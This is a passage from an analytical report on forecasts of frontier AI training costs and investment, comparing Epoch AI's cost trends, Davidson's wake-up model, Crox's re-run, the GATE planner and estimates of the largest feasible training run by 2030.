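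The choice of systems affects the measured growth rate much more. The 2023 study's main trend gives a small university project the same weight as Google's largest model, and the fitted cost of a typical system rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. Some of that growth came from researchers moving from a single graphics card to a cluster, which they could do only once. Spending by frontier developers started higher and grew more slowly.

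That accounts for a fall from 3.1 to 2.4 times a year, but Cottier's large-scale trend was only 1.6. The 2024 paper suggests that the way the 2023 study picked its large-scale systems lowered the figure. When the team used a similar method, selecting models by how far their training compute exceeded the general trend, it left out many early models and measured slower growth. The newer sample also runs to the end of 2023 and so includes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while the older one stopped in mid-2022.

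Google designs its own chips and doesn't sell them, so the team had to estimate their cost, at about $5,000 each. Without the models that used these chips, growth rises to about threefold a year, almost the same as in 2023. The difference between 2.4 and 3 therefore depends partly on what Google pays for its chips, which outsiders don't know.

The two studies have different growth rates but imply similar dates for a $233 billion training run. If costs started at GPT-4's $40 million and grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, a run would cost $233 billion in early 2033, only about a year later than on the plain 2023 trend, because the slower growth starts from a higher cost.

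### The Direct Approach's cautious inputs

In May 2023, between the two studies, Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model. Hadshar records that the model's default settings put the cost of the largest training run in 2023 at $60 million and assume that spending grows by 34% to 91.4% a year (an 80% interval). The middle of that range is about 60%, or 0.2 orders of magnitude, a year, which matches Cottier's growth rate after he deferred to Cotra. Epoch AI probably used his adjusted figure, although it described the defaults as extrapolations of historical trends and not as its staff's considered views.

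If the cost grows by 60% a year, it reaches $1 billion in about 2029. Even at the top of the range, it takes until 2027, which the 2024 paper later gave as its central projection. Epoch AI therefore assumed much slower growth in its forecasting model than it had measured. The 2024 measurement of 2.4 times a year, or 140% growth, is also well outside the range.

The model's defaults give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. When Hadshar replaced the defaults for current spending, spending growth and progress in algorithms with the tournament superforecasters' figures, the median moved to 2065, and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. Spending growth, which the superforecasters put at 6.4% to 11% a year, made the biggest difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms.

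### Faster growth in newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, while its table of individual models still gives 2.4. The higher figure seems to come from a narrower and more recent group of models than the 2024 sample, which goes back to 2015 and includes systems that play games and recognise images. According to the dashboard, the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 3.4.

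Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is the most expensive model in Epoch AI's table, at $500 million. Starting from that cost, a training run would reach $233 billion in mid-2032 if costs grow 2.4 times a year, or in the first half of 2030 if they grow 3.5 times a year. Both dates are earlier than 2036 and 2040, the years Cottier got by adjusting his trend downwards.

### How far to trust the trend

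Cottier's data were out of date before he published them. The most expensive system in them was Minerva, a Google language model. He thought it more than 70% likely that no run in 2022 had cost more, even counting unannounced runs. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, which cost about twelve times as much as Minerva on the 2024 estimate. Even the top of Cotra's range for secret runs, eight times the largest published one, would have been too low. The plain 2023 trend reaches $233 billion about two years earlier if it starts at $40 million instead of $3.27 million. With the same change, the slower large-scale trend reaches it more than five years earlier, because slower growth takes longer to make up the difference.

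OpenAI and Google don't disclose precise training costs for GPT-4 and Gemini, as Meyer (2024) points out in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Epoch AI's table has no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and none from Anthropic. Its only entry since August 2024 is Grok 4, which in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run. Because the trend depends on one company for its last two years, it is weak evidence of whether the leading developers are speeding up or slowing down.

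Even disclosed costs provide only a rough check on the method. Cottier's team found just two models whose developers had reported both the cost and the computation. OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to Meta's training log, while the amortisation method gave $700,000 and the rental method $1.5 million. For BLOOM, the reported budget implied about $1.2 million, between the two methods' estimates. The team considered its amortised estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on graphics chips, and a factor of five for those trained on Google's chips. The computation figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates the entries in its *Data on AI Models* as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence.

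Errors of this size hardly affect the growth rate if they stay constant, but they may have changed over time. If the estimates were right in 2016 and had fallen to half the true cost by 2023, actual growth would have been about 2.65 times a year instead of 2.4. Such a large error changes the growth rate fairly little, which is the best reason to trust it more than any single cost estimate. Using the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten also gives similar growth.

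Changing the period can matter far more. Lohn and Musser used essentially the same method as Cottier, but took their growth in computation from the 2018 OpenAI analysis that one of the tournament's teams had cited. That growth had been real but hadn't lasted. Extending it gave them a cost of $450 million for a run at the end of 2021. Cottier was 70% confident that the most expensive run of that year had cost less than a tenth as much.

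Part of the growth in training costs comes from longer training runs, which cost more even on the same cluster, and this part may not last either. According to Epoch AI, training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but training for more than about nine months would make little economic sense, and developers could reach that limit around 2027. If costs have grown 3.5 times a year and training time 1.4 times, spending on the hardware in use at any moment has grown about 2.5 times a year. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to increase that spending 3.5 times a year to keep training costs growing at the same rate.

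The method also doesn't show where the money will come from. A company with $100 billion in cash could fund GPT-4's final training run from its own reserves, but not a $233 billion run. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) similarly identifies investment as a possible bottleneck alongside electricity, because developers would struggle to raise enough capital to stay on the trend unless investors came to believe that the returns justified the cost. In its later projections of how many large models will exist by 2030, Epoch AI treats investment in the largest run as an uncertain input, with a conservative and an aggressive scenario on either side of the median.

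## Models in which investment responds to AI's returns

Some economic models try to explain why money is spent on AI, which a fitted trend does not do. In Davidson's model, from a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, investors are slow to react to AI's economic value, but react quickly once they reach a point called "wake-up". In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a hypothetical planner chooses the level of AI investment that would be best for the world's consumers, and would immediately spend about a quarter of the world's output on AI.

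### How Davidson breaks down spending

Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how fast effective compute grows, and so partly on how fast developers spend more on their largest runs. His model treats the cost of the largest run as a product of three numbers:

training-run spending = gross world product × share of it spent on chips × share of the chips used for the largest run

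Gross world product is the world economy's total annual output. The other two factors are separate because they can grow at very different speeds. Spending on chips is limited by how fast manufacturers can build factories. Davidson guessed that this spending would double about every three years, based on recent semiconductor revenue, factory construction times, and wartime growth in munitions production. The share of chips in the largest run can rise much faster because a developer can take over chips that already exist. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude when he wrote, and would still have room to grow by one or two in 2030.

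John Crox, who re-ran the model in 2025, lists the default growth rates in its interactive version. Gross world product grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for the largest run grows 54.75%. Together they give

1.03 × 1.19 × 1.5475 ≈ 1.9

so training-run spending nearly doubles each year. The largest run can never use more than 10% of the world's chips, however, and on these settings it reaches that limit around 2029 if wake-up doesn't come first. From then on, spending grows only as fast as total spending on chips, at 1.03 × 1.19, or about 1.23 times a year. That is slower than the 1.41 times a year in Cotra's forecast for the same period.

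These figures depend on how the rates compound. Davidson's report says all its growth rates are instantaneous, meaning they compound continuously rather than once a year. The three rates then add up to 76.75%, and spending grows by a factor of about 2.15 a year, falling to 1.25 at the limit. The difference from annual compounding is small here but large at the rates Crox used.

### The jump at wake-up

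Wake-up happens in the model when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. Wake-up can happen before anyone adopts the AI, because the trigger depends on what AI could do rather than on what it earns.

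Davidson expected investment to jump because the possible returns were so much larger than the amount being invested. People's work earns about half of a gross world product of roughly $100 trillion, so automating 20% of that work could add about $10 trillion a year, and the 6% threshold is worth about $3 trillion. Investment in AI software and hardware was then in the tens of billions of dollars. Davidson thought AI companies might reinvest their revenue, or impressive demonstrations might attract outside money. He didn't model either route in detail and only estimated how fast investment would grow overall.

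After wake-up, the share of chips used for the largest run triples each year until it reaches the limit. With continued growth in chip spending, training-run spending then grows about 3.7 times a year. (The report also gives the growth of this share as 72% a year, which would only double it. The default setting in the interactive version, 110%, matches the tripling if it compounds continuously.)

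The surge can't last long. If the largest run uses 1% of the world's chips at wake-up, it reaches the 10% limit about two years later, when its cost has risen about sixteenfold. If it already uses 6.5%, the surge ends in five months. Crox reports that on the original settings AI can automate 20% of tasks in about 2036, so wake-up may well come after the share has reached its limit. In that case wake-up wouldn't make training-run spending grow any faster, since spending on chips grows at 19% a year relative to output both before and after it. It would still raise research budgets, with growth in the labour and capital devoted to hardware research rising from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in labour for software research from about 20% to 25%.

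Davidson also set a higher ceiling than Cotra, letting spending on a training run rise to about 1% of gross world product, or roughly $1 trillion. Cotra's ceiling was 1% of US GDP, which Epoch AI calculated as $233 billion. A developer using 10% of the world's chips for one run would reach Davidson's ceiling only when the world was spending 10% of its output on chips. In his simulations, AI can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

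The spending path also responds to AI through economic growth. In the model, automating 20% of tasks multiplies gross world product by 1.2 to 2, and if spending shares stay fixed, the cost of the largest run rises in proportion. This loop continues after the surge ends and is the main way AI's usefulness keeps raising the budget.

Using the same distribution of computing requirements as Cotra, Davidson got a median date of 2043 for AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model. He attributed about two years of the difference to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a single training run. He attributed about six more to AI speeding up research and raising output, including the effect of the extra spending that a larger economy allows. Other changes account for the rest, and some of them push the date later.

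The main objection to this treatment of spending is that the model doesn't represent anyone's incentives to invest. Davidson lists this as a limitation and says the model relies on "hacky assumptions" about what happens before and after wake-up. The 6% threshold is his best guess, and he concedes that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure. An investor who expected AI to become valuable would also have good reason to invest before it crossed any threshold.

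Early investment of this kind seems to have happened. Epoch AI estimates that training costs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, which is faster than the model's default rate before wake-up. Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time. Crox defends the idea of a later jump by using the term wake-up only for trillions of dollars of investment across the whole supply chain. In early 2025 companies had announced hundreds of billions, mostly for AI chips. By Crox's definition, wake-up had not yet happened, so the fast growth came before it and the model's default for that period was too low.

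### Re-running the model with faster growth

Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's measurements of how fast developers were increasing their use of computation and improving their algorithms. The only spending assumption he changed was the annual growth in the share of chips used for the largest run, which he raised from 54.75% to 150% before wake-up and from 110% to 150% after it. He left growth in the share of world output spent on chips at 19%, because he thought in early 2025 that the AI boom hadn't yet led to a large expansion of chip production.

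| Growth a year | Davidson, before wake-up | Davidson, after wake-up | Crox, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross world product, without AI's effect | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of it spent on chips | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Share of chips used for the largest run | 54.75% | 110% | 150% |
| Training-run spending, if rates compound yearly | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| Training-run spending, if rates compound continuously | 2.2 times | 3.7 times | 5.6 times |

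Crox described his new setting as training costs that grow 2.5 times a year. But he applied that whole rate to the share of chips while the other two factors also kept growing, so total growth is 2.5 × 1.19 × 1.03, or about 3.1 times a year. To get 2.5 in total, he would have had to raise the share's growth to about 104%. If the interactive version compounds continuously, as the 110% setting suggests, spending grows 5.6 times a year until it reaches the limit.

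The faster growth also ends much sooner. Crox's list of changes doesn't mention the 10% limit, so he presumably left it in place. If rates compound yearly, the largest run must start at about 0.5% of the world's chips in 2022 for the original settings to reach 10% around 2029. If it instead grows 2.5 times a year from there, it reaches 10% around 2025. Spending growth then slows to the same 1.23 times a year. By 2029 the largest run costs about the same in both versions, apart from any effect of earlier automation on the economy. This would also explain why Crox found that raising the rate after wake-up hardly changed the date.

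His changes to the model's other inputs were larger. He raised the growth rate of inputs to software research from 18% to 140% a year. In the model, each doubling of these inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 a year (2.4^1.25) with his setting, compared with about 1.23 in the original. Continuous compounding would again make growth faster than he intended. He also raised the growth rate of inputs to hardware research from 1% to 14% a year.

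The other major revision concerned how much computation full automation needs. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He relied partly on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which those systems matched researchers working for roughly four hours. He put the effective compute behind such systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's model implies that going from 1% to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two revisions have these effects, separately and together:

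| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive version | 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement therefore moves the date by about eight years on its own, and the faster growth of inputs moves it by five or six. Most of the second effect probably comes from algorithms, because the change in spending soon runs into the limit. The AI investment boom therefore probably explains only a small part of the move from 2040 to 2028.

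The lower requirement is the weaker of the two revisions because it depends on an estimate that Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence. He argues that the result is still fairly robust. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement by a factor of only 2.5, to 5 × 10³² FLOP, if the gap between 1% and full automation is about six orders of magnitude. His conservative scenario widens this gap to eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

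### The slowdown Crox added

For his final scenarios, Crox calculated growth year by year in spreadsheets instead of using the interactive version. He thought companies could keep increasing their spending at the current pace only until about 2030. After that, each would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next system, and about as much again to serve users, for a total approaching $1 trillion. He therefore assumed that growth in training computation would start to slow in 2025, from 4 times a year to 3.25, then to 3 in 2027, 2.75 in 2028 and 2.5 in 2030. He also assumed that progress in algorithms would slow, at half the rate.

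If computation per dollar improves by 35% a year, as he assumes, this means spending growth falls from about 3x a year to about 1.85x. The central scenario still reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. At his rates, the slower growth between 2025 and 2028 leaves the largest run with roughly 40% of the computation it would otherwise have had. Algorithms and computation together are growing around tenfold a year by then, so the loss delays full automation by only about five months.

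The slowdown departs from the idea behind Davidson's model. Crox expected society to wake up to AI in 2026, with a surge of investment in chips, energy and AI companies, but in his spreadsheets the growth of training computation is slowing at that point. He justified this by saying that nobody was likely to spend close to $1 trillion unless AI seemed very near to full automation, but in his central scenario it is very near. A scenario consistent with this premise would probably have spending accelerate after 2026, unless physical limits prevented it.

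Crox's dollar figures soon looked too low. In his central scenario, developers train the leading systems of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a reader suggested that this was becoming an underestimate, he agreed, but he partly defended the forecast by distinguishing the cost of one training run from a company's whole budget. OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 were about $7 billion, and he cited an Epoch AI estimate that training its GPT-4.5 model had cost only $400 million, or about 6% of that. If final runs take such a small part of the budget, the forecast for the run may hold up even though the data centres cost far more. But he conceded that the model then can't show that the forecast is affordable, since a company has to pay for all its computation to be in a position to train the largest system.

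### The planner in GATE

GATE replaces the assumed growth rates with a calculation of how much investment is worthwhile. Spending on chips and research increases the world's effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for further investment. The link between effective compute and automation comes from Davidson's framework. AI starts to automate more tasks once the effective compute behind the best system passes a threshold, and each further tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all.

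A social planner, an economist's device for finding the best possible use of the world's resources, makes all the decisions. It chooses a plan that maximises

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt, from t = 0 onwards

where c is consumption per person, g is the growth rate of the population, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The defaults in *GATE* are 5% a year for β and 1.45 for η. With these values, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2.7 times less to them. The planner will therefore give up consumption today for a much richer future, but not without limit.

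Each year, the model divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories and buildings. It also divides computation between training new systems and running existing ones on each automated task, and assigns people to the remaining tasks. A computer program finds the plan by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the total over a horizon of about 160 years.

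Without some friction the planner would buy an enormous number of chips at once. Epoch AI therefore makes chips more expensive the faster the planner buys them, since producing many chips in a short time drives up their cost. If x is the amount of computing power added in a year, as a fraction of what already exists, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

The 2 is a timescale in years, and the 4 is an exponent that makes costs rise steeply. Adding a tenth of the existing stock costs about 1.3 times the normal price, adding half costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock in a year costs 10 times. Chips also wear out or fail at 30% a year, and just replacing them costs 2.3 times the normal price. Costs rise less steeply for ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2.

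The planner still invests heavily in AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. GATE's estimate of actual spending on computing hardware at the start of the simulation is $200 billion a year. The world saves about 27% of its output, so the planner would have to put the equivalent of almost all of those savings into AI. In the model, much of the money would otherwise have gone to investment in ordinary capital.

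The size of the potential gain explains the result. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward from four years away to three, and added $50 trillion to output in that extra year, the gain would be worth about $43 trillion when discounted at 5% a year, well above the cost. If the extra year of automation were ten years away, and people were by then consuming twice as much, the same gain would be worth only about $11 trillion. The case for spending so much now depends on automation being close.

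GATE also reverses the order of events in Davidson's model. Davidson's investors wait until AI can do 6% of tasks, while GATE's planner knows from the beginning how much effective compute each further task requires and pays for it before AI earns much. Spending on chips could eventually reach 10% of world output in Davidson's model, and investment in computing may exceed that share in GATE, but in GATE this happens at the start of the process instead of near the end.

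In announcing *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI listed the immediate jump to about 20% of world output among the model's unrealistic predictions and advised against treating the results as precise. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho argued that the $25 trillion should count as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they added that the harms of AI development have to be weighed against this. A result that a model's developers consider unrealistic is weak evidence for such a claim, unless the claim can be shown not to depend on the unrealistic part.

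### Why companies spend so much less

Potlogea and Ho considered several reasons for the gap between $25 trillion and actual investment, but couldn't identify the main one. They tested two of these reasons with optional additions to the model.

A company that pays for research may capture only a small part of the benefit, because its competitors learn from the results. GATE's developers expected this to matter a great deal and warned that ignoring it could bias the model substantially upwards. They represent it by dividing the research investment the planner considers by a constant. When Potlogea and Ho set this constant to 10, however, the model's investment in 2025 barely changed.

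This test is weaker than it appears. In GATE, the rate at which research improves chips and algorithms depends on research spending raised to the power of 0.14, so returns diminish very quickly. If the adjustment works as the paper describes, dividing the spending by 10 lowers its apparent effect by only about 28%, since 10^−0.14 is 0.72. The adjustment also leaves the returns on chips and data centres unchanged. Companies spend most of their money on these, even though a developer that builds a data centre can't collect all the value of the work its AI does, because customers keep some of it and competition lowers the price.

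The paper argues that the planner's choices might be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. But *GATE* also treats training as a fixed cost, because a developer can run any number of copies of a finished system without training it again. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of running those copies, the developer has nothing left to pay for the training. The planner doesn't have this problem, because it counts every benefit to consumers. Uncaptured returns could therefore explain much more of the gap than the test suggests.

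Uncertainty had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate all of them. Together with the adjustment for research, this reduced investment from 24% to about 15% of gross world product, or about $16 trillion, which is still far more than anyone spends.

Real investors are uncertain about much more than this. In GATE, the possible futures are identical until automation stops in one of them, so the planner knows exactly how much effective compute each level of automation needs. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of that requirement span many orders of magnitude. An investor who doesn't know whether full automation is five or thirty years away has much less reason to spend $16 trillion this year. Many investors would also put the chance of full automation well below 50%. Potlogea and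 Ho reported results for only one set of beliefs, which don't show how little a more sceptical planner would invest.

GATE doesn't model financing. Its planner owns everything the world produces and can decide to move a quarter of it into AI. A company has to pay from its profits, borrow, or sell shares, and it can go bankrupt if the returns arrive late. The planner's $25 trillion is about 65 times the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025. To invest that much, even if all their managers believed GATE's assumptions, these firms would have to persuade lenders and shareholders around the world to give up almost every other use of their savings. GATE has no interest rates, so the cost of borrowing doesn't rise as AI takes more of the world's savings, although the planner places a higher value on consumption as it becomes scarcer.

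The model's parameters may also overstate the returns to spending quickly. The cost of buying chips rises steeply but never becomes infinite, so the planner can always buy more. If current spending adds half of the existing computing stock in a year, then by the formula above, spending fifty times as much would add about 2.1 times the stock. The planner would get roughly four times as many chips and pay about twelve times as much for each. In reality, that many chips might not be available at any price. *GATE* cites data showing that a chip factory takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production. A strict limit on factory output would rule out most of the first year's spending, however valuable the chips were.

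The economist Ben Golub made related criticisms in a review for Epoch AI. He noted the paper's varied assumptions about adjustment costs and asked for a clearer economic justification of parts of the model, especially the trade-off between training and running AI. He also pointed out that AI research can cause harm, including political instability and loss of control over weapons, and that the people who decide how much to invest in it don't account for its wider benefits or harms. GATE omits these harms, so the investment its planner chooses isn't optimal for society even if all its economic assumptions are right.

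The returns also look too high because AI in the model can replace people in every task without extra equipment. Physical work would need robots, which take time and money to build. Partly as a result, output grows extremely fast. The default projection of 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 met with disbelief on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho agreed that this was extremely unlikely to be right, but replied that growth stayed fast with all the frictions they added. With uncertainty, uncaptured research returns and no movement of workers between tasks, the economy still grows 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks.

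They also noted that some AI researchers consider the model too cautious. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very quickly without rapid growth in the rest of the economy. Either change could make early investment more valuable and widen the gap with actual spending so far, so these criticisms are hard to use in defence of the $25 trillion figure.

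The available tests can't show precisely how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Epoch AI's later article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes GATE as having over forty parameters, and additions that can make the simulation especially unstable. Both tests of investor behaviour rely on such additions. *GATE* suggests that a version of the model with competing companies and market prices would be easier to check, because its predictions for wages and interest rates could be compared with real ones.

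## Forecasts of how much could be built by 2030

Cotra, Cottier and Davidson all estimated what developers would spend and how much computation the money would buy. In August 2024 Epoch AI instead examined supply. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI investigated whether that growth could physically continue until 2030. Six more years of it, starting from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times larger than the run for GPT-4. The GPT-4 run was itself 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-2, OpenAI's rudimentary text generator of 2019.

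### Four physical limits

Epoch AI examined electric power, chip production, training data, and the delays that arise when many chips exchange results. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. A token is a word or part of a word, or a comparable amount of image or video.

| Limit | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
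|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

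Epoch AI estimated the power one developer could get in three steps:

1. US data centres had a total capacity of about 40 GW, which grows to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year.
2. Uses other than AI take up 60 GW of that, if they grow 8% a year, and leave 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most capacity has a third of the 30 GW and puts 80% of its share into one run, which comes to about 8 GW.

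The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows. If growth were 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 GW would be left for AI, and at 20% about 60 GW would be left. This is much of the reason the range for power is so wide.

Packaging and fast memory constrain the supply of AI chips more than making the silicon does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had recently been expanding its packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year, and Epoch AI assumed that output of AI chips would grow at a similar rate. After allowing for the chips that would go to competitors or be used to serve users, Epoch estimated that one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s in a training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

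The estimate for data starts from the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, about 30 times the largest known training set. According to the Chinchilla result, developers should enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data would mean a model 30 times larger and 900 times the computation, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this estimate by counting images and video, but left out text generated by AI systems. The estimate is the most uncertain of the four because nobody knows how much a model learns from a second of video compared with a sentence.

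Delays matter because a model processes its data in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer before the next can start. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Beyond some size, a run can't finish within nine months however many chips the developer buys. This limit is well above the others.

A run has to fit within all four limits, so the lowest one determines its maximum size. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power the most likely constraint and chips the next. It called a run of that size "very likely" to be possible, which seems too confident. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is in the middle of the range for power across many sites, so if the estimate is roughly symmetrical, power would keep the run below that size almost half the time. Epoch AI could reply that it conservatively counted only the growth that utilities and analysts already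 forecast. A developer that paid for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power, for about 40% of the price of the chips.

### What the run would cost

Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion. A three-month run of that size needs about 30 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost $900 billion in 2024 at $30,000 each. If chips get 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year, the same computing speed would cost about $180 billion in 2030. A run twice as long needs half as many chips and costs about half as much. The 6 GW estimate assumes a run of about seven months, which would bring the hardware cost closer to $100 billion.

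The $200 billion is the price of a cluster, and a training run would cost much less. Under the amortisation method in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, three months of use would reduce the value of a new cluster at that price by about $15 billion. Spreading the price evenly over two years gives $25 billion for the same three months. In 2020, Cotra projected spending of about $6 billion on a run in 2030, so the feasible run would cost a few times more than she expected. Comparing her figure with the price of the whole cluster would wrongly suggest thirty times more.

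Epoch AI estimated what suppliers could deliver by 2030, not what a developer would spend. The largest training run that year will be the smaller of what a developer will pay for and what its suppliers can deliver. At the same prices, a developer with $20 billion for hardware could train a model with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, and its budget would limit the run to less than the central estimates for power and chips allow.

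The estimate also depends on spending. TSMC and the utilities plan their expansion around what they expect customers to buy, so their forecasts assume that demand for AI keeps growing. If developers cut their orders, less would be feasible in 2030, while a large increase in orders, placed early enough, would probably raise the limits. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, the analysis behind the earlier Apollo comparison, found that a national project could reach the scale of the 2030 run by the end of 2027.

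### Which returns would justify it

Epoch AI discussed the economics only briefly. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a $100 billion data centre, called Stargate, for 2028. Epoch AI thought investors might be persuaded to spend more if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year, or if AI could work independently in the background and fit easily into existing jobs. As Potlogea and Ho later did, it justified trillions of dollars of investment by the value of the world's labour, which it put at about $60 trillion a year.

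An appendix calculates how much people would give up to get full automation sooner. Consumption stays constant until automation arrives in year T and is unlimited afterwards. People are then equally happy with consumption c₁ and automation in year T₁, or with consumption c₂ and automation in year T₂, if

c₁ / c₂ = ((1 − β^(T₁+1)) / (1 − β^(T₂+1)))^(1/γ)

where β is the weight they give to next year relative to this one, and γ measures how much it hurts them to consume less. With β = 0.98 and γ = 1, bringing automation forward from 30 years away to 20 gives a ratio of 0.74. People would therefore give up 26% of their consumption every year until it arrived, or about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States.

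Epoch AI called these assumptions aggressive. The calculation gives the most that society should be willing to pay if the money does buy the ten years. Like GATE's planner, it doesn't show what a company would earn, so it can't settle whether companies will invest. Epoch AI left a thorough analysis of investment decisions outside the scope of the report, and concluded only that spending on this scale was "at least plausible".

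### What had changed by 2025

Google DeepMind commissioned a second report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 with a notice that the conclusions were the authors' own. It went further than the first on investment. Epoch AI now thought it fairly likely that the cost of training frontier models would keep growing by a factor of two to three each year until 2030, and made this its baseline forecast.

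| | August 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Price of the cluster | about $200 billion | about $200 billion |
| Power for the run | about 6 GW | about 10 GW |
| Will developers pay? | at least plausible | fairly likely |

In the newer report, a run half the size needs more power. Much of the difference probably comes from how long runs last. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to become three times longer, but by 2025 frontier runs seemed to have settled at around two months. A shorter run needs more chips working at once to do the same computation, so it needs more power and a more expensive cluster.

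The report's conclusion puts the cost of the largest models at "hundreds of billions of dollars", but its section on investment gives that as the price of the hardware and puts the amortised cost of a model in the billions. A separate summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, puts the cost of clusters at over $100 billion. Training costs grow 2.5 times a year, while the price of the largest clusters grows 1.9 times. Over five years, training costs would rise about 98-fold and cluster prices only 25-fold. With runs still lasting two months, both trends can continue only if developers use a larger part of each cluster or combine several clusters in one run. Epoch AI expects more training across several sites.

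The case for investment rests on four kinds of evidence:

- **Construction.** Developers were already building or planning the next clusters, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the trend would last until at least 2028.
- **Revenue.** Leading AI companies' revenue had been growing two to three times a year, and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued.
- **Share prices.** For Nvidia's profits to justify its valuation at the time, its revenue would have to reach about $200 billion a year, and its customers would have to earn even more from AI services.
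- **Productivity.** About a third of US work tasks can be done remotely. In Epoch AI's model, doubling output in a tenth of those tasks raises GDP by 1% to 2%, and doubling it in half of them raises GDP by 6% to 10%.

Construction is the strongest evidence because it shows what companies had already committed to, but it is a weak guide to spending after 2028. The revenue trend covers the whole period but is consistent with almost any conclusion. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in mid-2025. Doubling every year would bring it to $320 billion in mid-2030, and tripling every year would bring it to $2.4 trillion. Even the lower figure could support a $200 billion cluster, so the forecast doesn't depend on the fastest growth continuing.

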